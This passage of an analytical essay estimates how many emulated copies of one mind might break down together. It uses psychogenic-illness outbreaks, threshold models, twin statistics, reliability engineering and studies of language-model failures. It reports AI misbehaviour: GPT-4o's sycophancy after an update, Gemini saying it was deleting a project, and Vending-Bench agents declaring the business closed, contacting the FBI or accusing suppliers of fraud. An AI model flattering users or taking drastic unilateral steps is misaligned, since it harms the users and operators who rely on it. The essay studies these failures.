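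Knowing who fell ill first doesn't show that one person's illness caused the other's. Suppose two people become friends because they are both pessimists, and pessimism makes depression more likely. One becomes depressed in March and the other in June. This looks like contagion, although neither affected the other. In 2011, Shalizi and Thomas showed that observation generally can't separate contagion from such similarity unless researchers have measured the traits that produce both the friendship and the illness. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had already found that the usual methods made acne, headaches and even height appear to spread between teenage friends.

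Friendship can also result from the illness. Martindale and Mink report that the Le Roy patients did not belong to one social group at first but formed a new one around their disorder. A researcher who mapped their friendships afterwards would have found a close group of friends, all girls with tics, and might have concluded that the tics had spread through it.

Contagion can be harder to distinguish from a shared cause among copies, because they are alike in nearly everything. Suppose an owner starts one copy of a bookkeeper each day and seats it beside the previous one. If every copy develops dementia at 59, the illness will seem to spread from desk to desk, although no copy has caught it from another. Shared peculiarities would also be weaker evidence of contagion. Seven copies of one woman might all start shouting about French fries independently, which seven strangers are unlikely to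 do.

In another way, copies would make the problem much easier. Human friends choose each other, but an owner could assign copies to offices at random. If a collapse in one office were then followed by more collapses there than elsewhere, prior similarity couldn't explain it. The copies in an office might still share a bad manager, so he would need a second experiment: tell a randomly chosen half of the copies that a colleague has collapsed, and tell the others that she is on leave. Any extra breakdowns in the half that heard the truth would be due to the news. (The experiment requires lying to half the copies and possibly making the others ill.)

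### Thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of how behaviour such as rioting spreads. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before he or she will. In his best-known example, 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99:

1. The person with threshold 0 starts to riot without any encouragement.
2. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in.
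3. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other 99 people stayed the same. The first person would still riot, but nobody would join in, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first. A tiny difference between two crowds can therefore decide whether one person riots or everyone does.

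The same arithmetic applies if people break down instead of rioting. New copies of one template would all have the same threshold, *k*. No other copy is affected until *k* have broken down, and then all the rest follow. If *k* is ten and there are 10,000 copies, the first nine breakdowns don't affect the others, but the tenth causes the remaining 9,990 to break down.

Something other than contagion must therefore cause the first *k* breakdowns. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has an independent 1% chance of breaking down in a year, which gives about two breakdowns a week, and the copies react only to breakdowns in the current week. At least ten breakdowns would happen by chance in the same week about once in 600 years, while at least five would happen more than twice a year. The size of the population matters as much as the threshold. With 100,000 copies, nearly every week would bring at least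 ten breakdowns. A large workforce would be safer if the copies reacted to the share of their colleagues who had broken down, so an owner would do better to report that "one in a thousand" had broken down than that "a hundred" had.

As copies diverge, their thresholds will too. Granovetter also examined thresholds that follow a bell curve. Suppose 100 copies have an average threshold of 25:

| Standard deviation of the thresholds | Copies that break down |
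|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 12 | About 4 |
| 13 | All 100 |
| 50 | About 90 |

If all the copies have the same threshold, none breaks down unless an outside cause breaks 25 of them. If the thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, the two most fragile copies break down on their own and set off about two more. At 13, there are just enough fragile copies to start a chain that continues until every copy has broken down. Some copies hold out again only when the differences are very large. Divergence would protect some copies from a common shock, as the calculation about resilience showed, but moderate divergence could make a spontaneous epidemic more likely. Resetting the copies every evening would prevent this by keeping their thresholds the same.

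The model can't show that minds have such thresholds, or that anyone would break down merely because enough others had. In Tennessee, most students who saw an ill person or knew an ill classmate stayed well, even during an alarm that convinced many of them they might have been poisoned. If the bookkeeper was like those students, her *k* might be so high that she would never catch a breakdown.

### What another copy's collapse would tell her

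The students in McMinnville were afraid of a gas that wasn't there, but a copy who learned that another copy had broken down would have a real reason to be afraid. Both came from the same mind, so she might break down too.

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance that she has a hidden weakness that will make 80% of her copies break down within ten years. Without the weakness, 1% will break down. Her own risk is therefore about 9%. She then hears that a copy ten years older, the only one she knows anything about, has broken down. This is 80 times as likely if the weakness exists, so the chance that she has it rises from 10% to 90%, and her risk rises to 72%. News of a stranger's breakdown would hardly change either figure.

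This could frighten her into a breakdown. People can usually tell themselves that a patient was different from them, perhaps more anxious or less lucky. The bookkeeper couldn't easily do that, and she might watch herself for symptoms until she found some. The other copies would then take each collapse from fear as further evidence of the weakness. A false belief could spread this way even if the first copy had collapsed because of something that didn't affect the others, such as a fault in her computer.

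She could also take the same news as a warning. She might give up the client who had worn the other copy down, ask for help at the first bad night, or ask her owner to save her state while she was still well. Watching older copies of herself would be useful for the same reason. Hartung and colleagues found that patients who saw a specialist sooner after their symptoms began improved more. This is consistent with early warning being helpful, but people whose illness is milder or more recent may just recover more easily.

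Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the bookkeeper can do anything about the danger. The warning is useful if the other copy collapsed from overwork, but if that copy developed untreatable dementia, it mostly gives the bookkeeper something to dread. Much also depends on what else she hears. If she had learned instead that the one older copy she knew of was still well, the chance of a weakness would have fallen from 10% to about 2%. An owner who announced collapses but never mentioned the older copies who were well would spread more fear than the facts justified.

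### Keeping the copies apart

Separation is a standard treatment for mass psychogenic illness, and Jones writes that most patients recover quickly once they leave the place where the outbreak began. But patients can also recover without being separated. *A case report of mass conversion disorder* reports that all 25 schoolgirls affected by an outbreak in Nepal recovered within three months after counselling and reforms at their school.

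An owner could prevent contagion by isolating each copy completely, in its own virtual office with no news of the others. A weakness in the template, a fault in the program or an illness due at 59 would still affect isolated copies as much as any others. The copies would also lose the warning that another's collapse could give them, and the colleagues who might have helped them cope. Clients might still tell a copy what had happened to the others, and if she discovered that her owner had hidden a hundred collapses, she would have good reason to fear the worst. In McMinnville, rumours of a cover-up persisted even though officials had publicised their test results.

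Copies in small groups would still get most of the benefits of company. Suppose the owner puts the 10,000 copies into 1,000 offices of ten, and each copy hears only about its own office. Even if two collapses in a week were enough to break everyone who heard of them, that would happen by chance in one of the offices only about once every 12 years, and the outbreak would spread no further than the ten copies there. With the same threshold, if all 10,000 heard about every collapse, they would all break down within a week or two.

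He could also keep a few copies completely isolated. If they stayed well while the others collapsed, contact between copies would be a likely cause. If they collapsed too, he could rule out contagion in the isolated copies and look for the fault in the template, the program or something that had reached every copy.

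## What instances of one language model have in common when they fail

Nobody can yet test copies of a human mind, but companies already run many copies of one language model at once. A company loads the same weights, or learned numbers, onto many computers, and each conversation is an instance. Every new conversation starts from the same state, and instances differ only in what they read, what instructions they receive and which words the model picks at random.

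Language model failures are weak evidence about human minds. A language model is trained to predict text and then trained further to be useful, not copied from a brain, and either stage of training could produce faults that no human has. Its weights also stay fixed during a conversation while only the text in its context changes, so an instance that fails after a hundred messages may have little in common with a bookkeeper who fails after ten years. An instance "breaks down" when it stops doing its task, repeats itself or writes as if in despair. The term describes only behaviour, because nobody can tell from the text whether the instance feels anything.

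If many instances misbehave in the same way, the cause could be a tendency in the weights, an update the company sent to all of them, or text they read from one another. A tendency in the weights should appear in unconnected conversations on any date. The effects of an update should start when the company releases it and stop when it is withdrawn. Misbehavior that spreads through text should appear only in instances that have read text from other instances.

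### What ten agents are worth

Ordinary mistakes are easier to count than breakdowns. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on sets of 50 questions from a test of popular misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. When instances of the same model answered separately, the correlation between their errors averaged about 0.68 across four models, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the instances got the same questions wrong, and 0 would mean that one instance's mistakes did not help predict another's.

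This correlation determines how many independent agents a group is worth:

1. Suppose each agent's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*.
2. The average error of *N* agents then has variance *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.
3. The average error of *M* independent agents has variance *v*/*M*.
4. The two are equal when *M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, *M* is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more agents hardly raises *M*, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. If the bookkeeper's copies were as alike as these instances, asking 10,000 of them to check the same accounts would be equivalent to getting about 1.5 independent opinions.

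Begin and colleagues also had Llama agents bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. Ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%), and accuracy was about the same with five agents as with 40. The agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.70. Most of that correlation was present without any contact, since separate instances of Llama had a correlation of 0.59. The rest may come from mutual influence, because each agent in the market could see a price that reflected earlier bets.

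Much of the correlation in errors wasn't specific to one set of weights. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Some questions are hard for any model, and all the models had learned from similar text. Questions about popular misconceptions probably exaggerate the correlation, because the same false beliefs appear all over the internet.

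More randomness made instances less alike. When the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 71% to 62%. The experiment with 1,000 identical requests had used a temperature of zero. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

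Training had the opposite effect. Companies often adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, and this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one version of a model called Tulu 3 and from 0.47 to 0.75 in another. Training a template intensively for one kind of work might likewise make its copies more useful but also more alike in their mistakes.

An owner can't learn from these figures how many copies would break down together. The figures describe errors on the same questions, whereas copies with different clients would face different ones. A wrong answer is also a much smaller failure than a breakdown, and breakdowns may not be correlated to the same degree.

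### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Even minds with nothing special in common make some of the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to protect critical software by having several teams each write their own version of a program and using the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, yet on a million random inputs their programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

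*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs were equally difficult, both would fail on one input in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the inputs are hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program still fails on 1% of inputs, but both now fail on one in 1,000. If copies of three different people collapsed in the same week, the week might have been hard for all of them, so an owner couldn't assume that they had influenced one another or shared a weakness.

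*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a preliminary test, and 27 of these made no errors on a million random inputs. But there were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed together, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

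That comparison understates the overlap. The expected figure is as high as 115 largely because one bad program failed on more than 10,000 inputs, so some of its failures were bound to coincide with those of other programs. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 shared failures, when chance would have produced about three.

Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. If the points are at (0, 0), (5, 0.1) and (10, 0), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of about 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 125. Models from several companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

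Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. This is fairly encouraging for an owner who runs half of his copies on a second emulation program. The two programs would probably share some faults, but the second could still prevent many failures.

Voting among several solutions helps less when they all come from one model than when they come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then combined the solutions by vote in groups of three or five. Groups that mixed models achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24–27% for groups from a single model.

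Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests it failed. This seems to conflict with the finding that different roles made agents' errors less alike, but the tasks were very different. Playing a sceptic may change an agent's answer to a question about a popular myth, but an agent that misunderstands a programming problem may well still misunderstand it when asked for an unconventional solution.

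The solutions also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allowed. Nogueira and colleagues scored how far each pair of solutions' shared failures exceeded chance, and the average score rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on extreme ones. Part of the rise occurred because there were about twice as many extreme tests, and this kind of score grows with the number of tests. But the gap in scores between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models more than doubled, which the number of tests alone can't explain. Copies that seemed quite different in ordinary work might therefore be much more alike in an emergency.

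### Mistakes shared by different models

Shared errors are common even among models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

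More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. They may be converging on the same way of thinking. But accurate models get only the trickiest questions wrong, and those questions may each have one especially plausible wrong answer, which could explain some of the agreement.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for tempting answers by checking how often other models chose them. They also measured how similarly 38 models wrote by compressing their responses in pairs, since two texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests, and their agreement beyond chance was about half that of the most similar pairs. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. If the same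 is true of minds, an owner couldn't tell how far two copies had diverged just from what they talked about.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher overlap in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. However, he defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), which makes errors correlate even when the forecasts contain no information. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with humans is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

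Still, different people probably differ more than these models do, because they haven't all learned from the same few trillion words. So replacing half of a group of emulated bookkeepers with emulations of someone else might make their failures more independent than switching language models would.

### The GPT-4o update

An update can change the behaviour of every instance of a model within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

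In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update therefore seems to have released a tendency the model already had. The timing still suggests that the update was the trigger, and no instance had to learn flattery from another.

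Before OpenAI released the new version, its automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The problem was hard to notice partly because flattery is less obvious than a crash, and someone who talks to a single flattering instance may simply enjoy the conversation.

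Suppose the bookkeeper's owner releases an update to make her copies more cheerful, and it also makes them reckless. Each client might think their own bookkeeper was in a good mood, and only someone who compared many copies would notice that all 10,000 had changed at once. Withdrawing the update might not be enough. GPT-4o's weights did not change as people used it, so restoring the old version removed the fault from the model. But an emulated brain that had run with the update for several subjective months would have formed new memories and habits, so the owner might also have to restore the copies from a save made before the update.

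### Despair in Gemini and Gemma

In the summer of 2025, users posted conversations in which Google's model Gemini failed at a programming problem and repeatedly called itself a failure and a disgrace. In some cases it said it was deleting the whole project. A Google manager called the fault an infinite looping bug, and Google DeepMind told the news site Ars Technica that it affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic. The conversations were unconnected and began at different times, so the most likely cause is a tendency in the shared weights. The low rate doesn't show that most instances would have avoided the loop in the same situation, because most conversations don't involve repeated failure at the same task.

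Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model scored each response for signs of distress from 0 (none) to 10 (incoherent breakdown). In conversations with eight attempts, over 70% of those with Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, reached 5 or more, compared with below 1% for models from other companies. Gemini also scored high, and its responses were harshly self-critical but coherent.

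Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 after the first attempt to 5.5 after the eighth. If someone had started 10,000 such conversations at the same time and rejected every answer at the same pace, most of the instances would have become distressed within a few messages of one another. They wouldn't have needed any contact, only the same weights and treatment. But nearly 30% would have stayed below the threshold, even though nothing distinguished them at the start.

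The researchers traced the difference between models to the later stages of training. Before those stages, when Gemma and two models from other developers continued partly written answers, the text they wrote showed similar levels of distress. Further training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the others. So instances can share a weakness that comes from how a company trained the model for its job. Training an emulation for bookkeeping might similarly introduce a weakness that the original person never had.

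Reassurance helped only partly. When Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that difficult puzzles were nothing personal, the average score in shorter conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored at least 5. Retraining it on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers worked much better, reducing the share of highly distressed responses from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests. Some internal signs of negative emotion also decreased, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned to hide its distress. Soligo and colleagues still warn that in more capable models such retraining might remove the expression of distress without removing its cause.

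A similar repair to a template would protect every copy started from it afterwards, but no psychiatrist knows how to make such a repair to a human brain. An owner who only taught his bookkeepers not to complain would lose the easiest way of noticing that something was wrong.

### Instances that talk to one another

Instances can also push one another further in a direction they all favour. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes free conversations between two instances of Claude. In 90–100% of these conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness. Most moved on to expressions of mutual gratitude and talk of spiritual unity, and some ended in strings of emoji or near-silence. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not intentionally train the model to do it. In tests that gave Claude a particular task or role,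 about 13% of conversations still went this way within 50 turns.

The pairs had no contact with each other, so their similarity suggests a shared tendency. Influence within each pair probably matters too, because each instance responds to the other's replies and nobody changes the subject. Even if each reply is only slightly more spiritual than the last, 30 replies may be enough to reach bliss. A better test would pair Claude with a different model, or with a script that answers politely but adds nothing. If Claude drifted towards bliss with any partner, the tendency alone would be enough to explain the drift.

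Instances absorbed in blissful conversation stop doing anything useful, even though they aren't in despair. Ten copies of the bookkeeper in one office might reinforce each other's inclinations in the same way, whether towards gloom or a new religion. An owner could reduce this risk by mixing emulations of different people in each office.

### Runs that go wrong at different times

Instances of one model can also have very different fates in the same job. In Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*'s simulation, language models run a vending machine for months of simulated time. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by email and has them stocked. Every model had five runs:

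| Model | Runs that increased its net worth | What happened in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4 of 5 | Typed out its commands instead of issuing them, for about 1,300 messages |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 of 5 | Declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 5 | Failed early, with few sales |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | Failed within days, with no sales |

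The bad runs often began with the same misunderstanding about delivery dates. The agent tried to stock goods on the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given, although they might not arrive until later that day. When this failed, it treated the error as a disaster instead of checking again. Several models made this mistake, so the task itself seems to have made it likely. Their next actions depended more on the model. For example, one instance of Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier of fraud and demanded payment within one second.

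Because the runs were separate, neither contact between them nor a sudden update can explain the failures. The agents shared a tendency to misread delivery dates, but this did not make them all collapse together. Claude's sales continued for 102 simulated days on average, but for only about 18 in its worst run. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages of apparent despair, when it noticed the date on an old email and went back to selling. Small differences in what an agent had ordered, or when it checked its stock, were apparently enough to determine whether it succeeded or failed.

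Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because their working memory filled up, which would mean that they failed at a kind of set age. They found almost no relation between when a model's memory filled and when its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17 across nine models). On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. These averages don't rule out some other cause of failure at a set age, but the wide variation between runs makes one unlikely.

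The models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are out of date, and five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Later research has used many more runs. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten models on 396 tasks, repeating each task three times under each of two setups. They looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working systematically. To detect these, they checked whether the agent's most recent actions had suddenly become a disorderly mixture. Even the model most prone to meltdowns had them in only 19% of its runs.

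The true rate of breakdown could be higher, because an agent that repeats one useless action counts as orderly by this measure. It could also be lower, because an agent may switch between tools for good reasons. The stronger models had more meltdowns, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious plans. If that is right, a template's skill at short tasks does not guarantee that her copies will stay steady during long ones.

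Repeated runs are not independent, however. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would occur only 2% of the time. Some tasks must therefore have been reliably easy for GPT-4o and others reliably hard. Similarly, nearly all the copies of the bookkeeper that worked for one difficult client might fail, while copies with easier clients carried on as before.

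## How large a simultaneous breakdown the evidence implies

Twin studies give a rough estimate of how many copies of one person would fall ill. The estimate relies on a simple model that treats copies as if they were identical twins, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. Schizophrenia is the best example because it is serious and researchers have measured it in large samples.

### One risk for each template

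Suppose every template has its own lifetime risk, *p*, which is the chance that any one of its copies will break down if it lives a full human life. Copies of the same template share the same *p* but otherwise fall ill independently. Two published figures then limit how *p* can vary between templates:

1. The average of *p* over all templates, E[*p*], equals the share of people who ever develop the illness, *m*. For schizophrenia this is about 1%.
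2. The chance that two copies of a randomly chosen template both break down is the average of *p*², or E[*p*²].
3. Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that one copy breaks down if another has. This is the concordance, *C* = E[*p*²]/E[*p*], and the Danish twin study put it at 33%.

Epidemiologists use this reasoning for physical illness. *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk* (Valberg, Stensrud and Aalen, 2018) derives the same formula for relatives who share a risk. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* (Stensrud and Valberg, 2017) applies it to identical twins and 15 kinds of cancer. Both papers conclude that risk is much more unequal than people tend to assume from family resemblance.

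If *C* were 1%, the same as *m*, every template would have a 1% risk. If *C* were 100%, one template in 100 would lose all its copies and the other 99 would lose none. An owner who chose a template at random would expect to lose 1% of his copies in either case, but in the second he would have a 1% chance of losing them all.

At the real figure of 33%, copying one person is still a considerable gamble. Among 10,000 different people, about 100 would develop schizophrenia, with a standard deviation of 10. For 10,000 copies of one randomly chosen person, the expected number is also 100, but the standard deviation is about 566. (The variance of *p* is *m*(*C* − *m*), or 0.0032, whose square root is 5.66%.) An owner could reduce the standard deviation to about 57 by running 100 copies of each of 100 people.

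### Most templates safe, a few disastrous

To say how many templates are dangerous, we have to assume a shape for the distribution of *p*. Both papers use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The two twin figures determine both parameters:

- *a* + *b* = (1 − *C*)/(*C* − *m*) = 0.67/0.32, or about 2.09
- *a* = *m*(*a* + *b*), or about 0.021

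With these values, 88% of templates have a risk below 0.1%. Just under 3% have a risk above 10%, and they account for about four-fifths of all breakdowns. About one template in 265 would lose more than half its copies.

The owner can also use the copies' own histories to update the estimate of *p*. If *k* out of *n* copies have broken down over full lives, the expected risk for the next copy is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). One breakdown in one copy raises the estimate from 1% to 33%, and three in three raise it to 59%. If 100 copies live full lives without the illness, the estimate falls to 0.02%, or two expected breakdowns among the next 10,000 copies. At 1,000 times human speed, 50 more subjective years take about 18 days, so such a test might be practical. The result would apply only to copies that lived in the same conditions.

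These results depend partly on the choice of a beta distribution. The table compares it with two alternatives that have the same *m* and *C*. The first, a simplified form of a two-group model that Valberg and colleagues use, gives 3% of templates a risk of 33% and the rest no risk. The second is the liability-threshold model from the twin studies.

| | Two groups | Beta | Liability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
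| Templates with a risk above 10% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Templates that lose over half their copies | None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Chance that none of 10,000 copies breaks down | 97% | 83% | 69% |
| Expected risk after two breakdowns in two copies | 33% | 49% | 55% |
| Expected risk after three in three | 33% | 59% | 67% |
| Expected risk after 100 healthy lives | Almost 0 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

All three put the share of dangerous templates at about 3%, but they differ on how bad the worst templates are. Concordance can't settle this because it is measured in pairs of twins. Researchers would need to find identical triplets of whom two are already ill and see how often the third falls ill too, but such triplets are very rare.

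For some physical diseases, researchers can use ordinary families instead. Valberg and colleagues report that a man's risk of testicular cancer is about six times the average if one brother has had it and 22 times if two have. In their two-group model, these figures imply that 1% of the population has about 31 times the risk of everyone else.

I wouldn't trust the beta distribution for very low risks. It implies that half of all templates have a risk below one in a hundred trillion, which is absurd because a head injury or brain infection could presumably make almost anyone psychotic. The liability model's median of about one in a million is also suspiciously low.

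### If copies are more alike than twins, or the illness is common

Copies share more than twins do, so their concordance may be higher than 33%. If it is 53%, the beta distribution gives an expected risk of 77% after three out of three copies break down, and about one template in 135 would lose more than half its copies. If it is 65%, the highest concordance that Priol and colleagues report for identical twins, the expected risk after the same three breakdowns would be 85%.

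Choosing someone healthy at 35 lowers *m*. At least three-quarters of schizophrenia cases begin by that age, so *m* for such a template is probably nearer 0.25%, or about 25 expected breakdowns among 10,000 copies.

Common illnesses are more likely than rare ones to affect most of the copies. For major depression, the threshold model and the Swedish twin figures imply that, for about one template in 12, more than half the copies would become depressed at some point. Far fewer copies would suffer a lasting breakdown, since many people recover.

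### When the breakdowns would happen

The figures so far are lifetime figures. If 6,000 of 10,000 copies broke down over 40 years, their owner would have a serious problem, but the breakdowns would not be simultaneous. The calendar time between a copy's start date and its breakdown is the subjective time it takes to break down divided by its speed.

Suppose a template is so vulnerable that all 10,000 copies will break down, on average after 24 subjective years, with a standard deviation of one subjective year. If the timing follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of the breakdowns will fall within a period of two subjective years. The length of that period in calendar time depends on how the owner runs the copies:

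| Speed | Start | Calendar period containing two-thirds of breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Together | 2 years |
| 1 | Evenly over 30 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | Together | 17.5 hours |
| 1,000 | Evenly over 30 days | About 20 days |
| Around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 10% | Together | About 46 hours |

Staggering the copies' starts over a month makes almost no difference at human speed, because the breakdowns are already spread over years. At 1,000 times human speed, it spreads the breakdowns over weeks instead of less than a day, which gives the owner time to pause the remaining copies after the first ones break down.

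The time a copy takes to reach a given subjective age is inversely proportional to its speed. At 1,000 times human speed, 24 subjective years take nearly nine days, and a copy running 10% slower takes almost a day longer. If half the copies ran at 1,000 times human speed and half at 500, the slower half would break down about nine days after the faster half.

A spread of one subjective year is probably too narrow for schizophrenia. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia* reports a correlation of 0.68 between twins' ages at onset, which implies a standard deviation of about six years among copies. A standard deviation of one year would require a correlation of about 0.99. With a standard deviation of six years, two-thirds of the breakdowns would occur within a period of about four days at speed 1,000 if the copies started together.

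Even if all 10,000 copies of a template were going to break down, only about 77 of them would do so in the worst week at human speed with the one-year spread, and about 13 with the six-year spread. An inherited illness alone could therefore hardly cause a simultaneous breakdown unless the copies ran very fast.

A shared stressor doesn't have this limitation, because it can affect copies of every age on the same day. Estimating how many copies would break down together requires a model of shocks, and engineers have been developing such models since the 1970s.

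### The beta-factor method

Engineers who install two safety valves in case one fails need to know how often both will fail together. Marvin Rausand and Mary Ann Lundteigen, reliability engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe the main methods in a set of lecture slides. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the beta-factor method is perhaps the most widely used. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. (It has nothing to do with the beta distribution.)

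The method divides each unit's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest happen independently. For example, if two valves each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and β is 5%:

1. The chance of a shared failure is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%.
2. The chance that both fail independently is 0.95% × 0.95%, or about 0.009%.
3. The total is about 0.059%, or one in 1,700. Without the shared cause it would be one in 10,000.

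Adding a third valve would almost eliminate the second figure but leave the first unchanged. Similarly, spare copies of the bookkeeper would protect their owner from scattered breakdowns but not from shared ones.

Engineers often choose β by answering a checklist about how similar the units are and how far apart they are. In IEC 61508, an international safety standard, the checklist has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment. Another checklist, from 1987, gives 30% if every answer is the worst possible. A pair of copies would need a β of about 33% to match the twin concordance for schizophrenia. The comparison is loose, since twins who both fall ill may do so years apart, while engineers usually count failures close together in time. But it suggests that copies of one mind would be poor backups for one another by industrial standards.

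The method is also too crude for 10,000 copies because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. After two early breakdowns, the chance of a third would be about 99% under this method, compared with 49% under the beta distribution. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a refinement with a separate probability for each further failure. In one version, engineers assume a 50% chance that a third unit fails once two have failed. That is close to the 49% above, but it comes from expert judgment, so the agreement is not evidence that either number is right for minds.

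### Shocks that break only some copies

The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, is better suited to breakdowns caused by bad news. It assumes that shocks arrive at random and that every unit has the same chance of failing in each shock. In an example from the slides, three units face a shock about once every 11 years, and each has a 20% chance of failing when a shock arrives. All three fail in only 0.8% of shocks. Even so, shocks account for about 94% of the chance that all three will be out of action when needed, because three independent failures between annual tests are very unlikely.

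If each of 10,000 copies had the same 20% chance of breaking down, a shock would break about 2,000 of them, nearly always between 1,900 and 2,100. An owner who knew the probability could predict the number closely, but he would have to learn the probability for each kind of shock and each template.

The model also requires engineers to know how often shocks happen, including shocks that cause no failures, which people rarely record. Researchers who study breakdown have the same difficulty, because hospitals record the patients who arrive after a disaster, but nobody records every time an office receives bad news and stays calm.

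Neither method covers contagion. The most comprehensive definition of common-cause failure that Rausand and Lundteigen quote, which dates from 1980, excludes cascades, in which one unit's failure causes the next unit to fail. Adding contagion to these estimates would also require knowing the copies' thresholds.

### The missing measurements

For machines, engineers can check such models against experience. *CCF Parameter Estimates*, from the Idaho National Laboratory, draws on 15 years of recent failure data from American nuclear plants. With these data, analysts can count how many similar components failed together and calculate the models' parameters from that.

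No comparable record exists for minds. Nobody has measured the concordance of copies or the spread in their subjective ages at breakdown. Nobody knows how often a severe stressor would reach all the copies or what share of them it would break. Even *m* is doubtful, because it is based on diagnoses in people with bodies and ordinary lives, and some of those diagnosed go on working.

An owner could measure some of these quantities with a few hundred copies, but only for the templates and conditions he tested. To learn how risk varies between templates, he would also need to scan many people. If 3% of templates have a risk above 10%, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 40% of the time.
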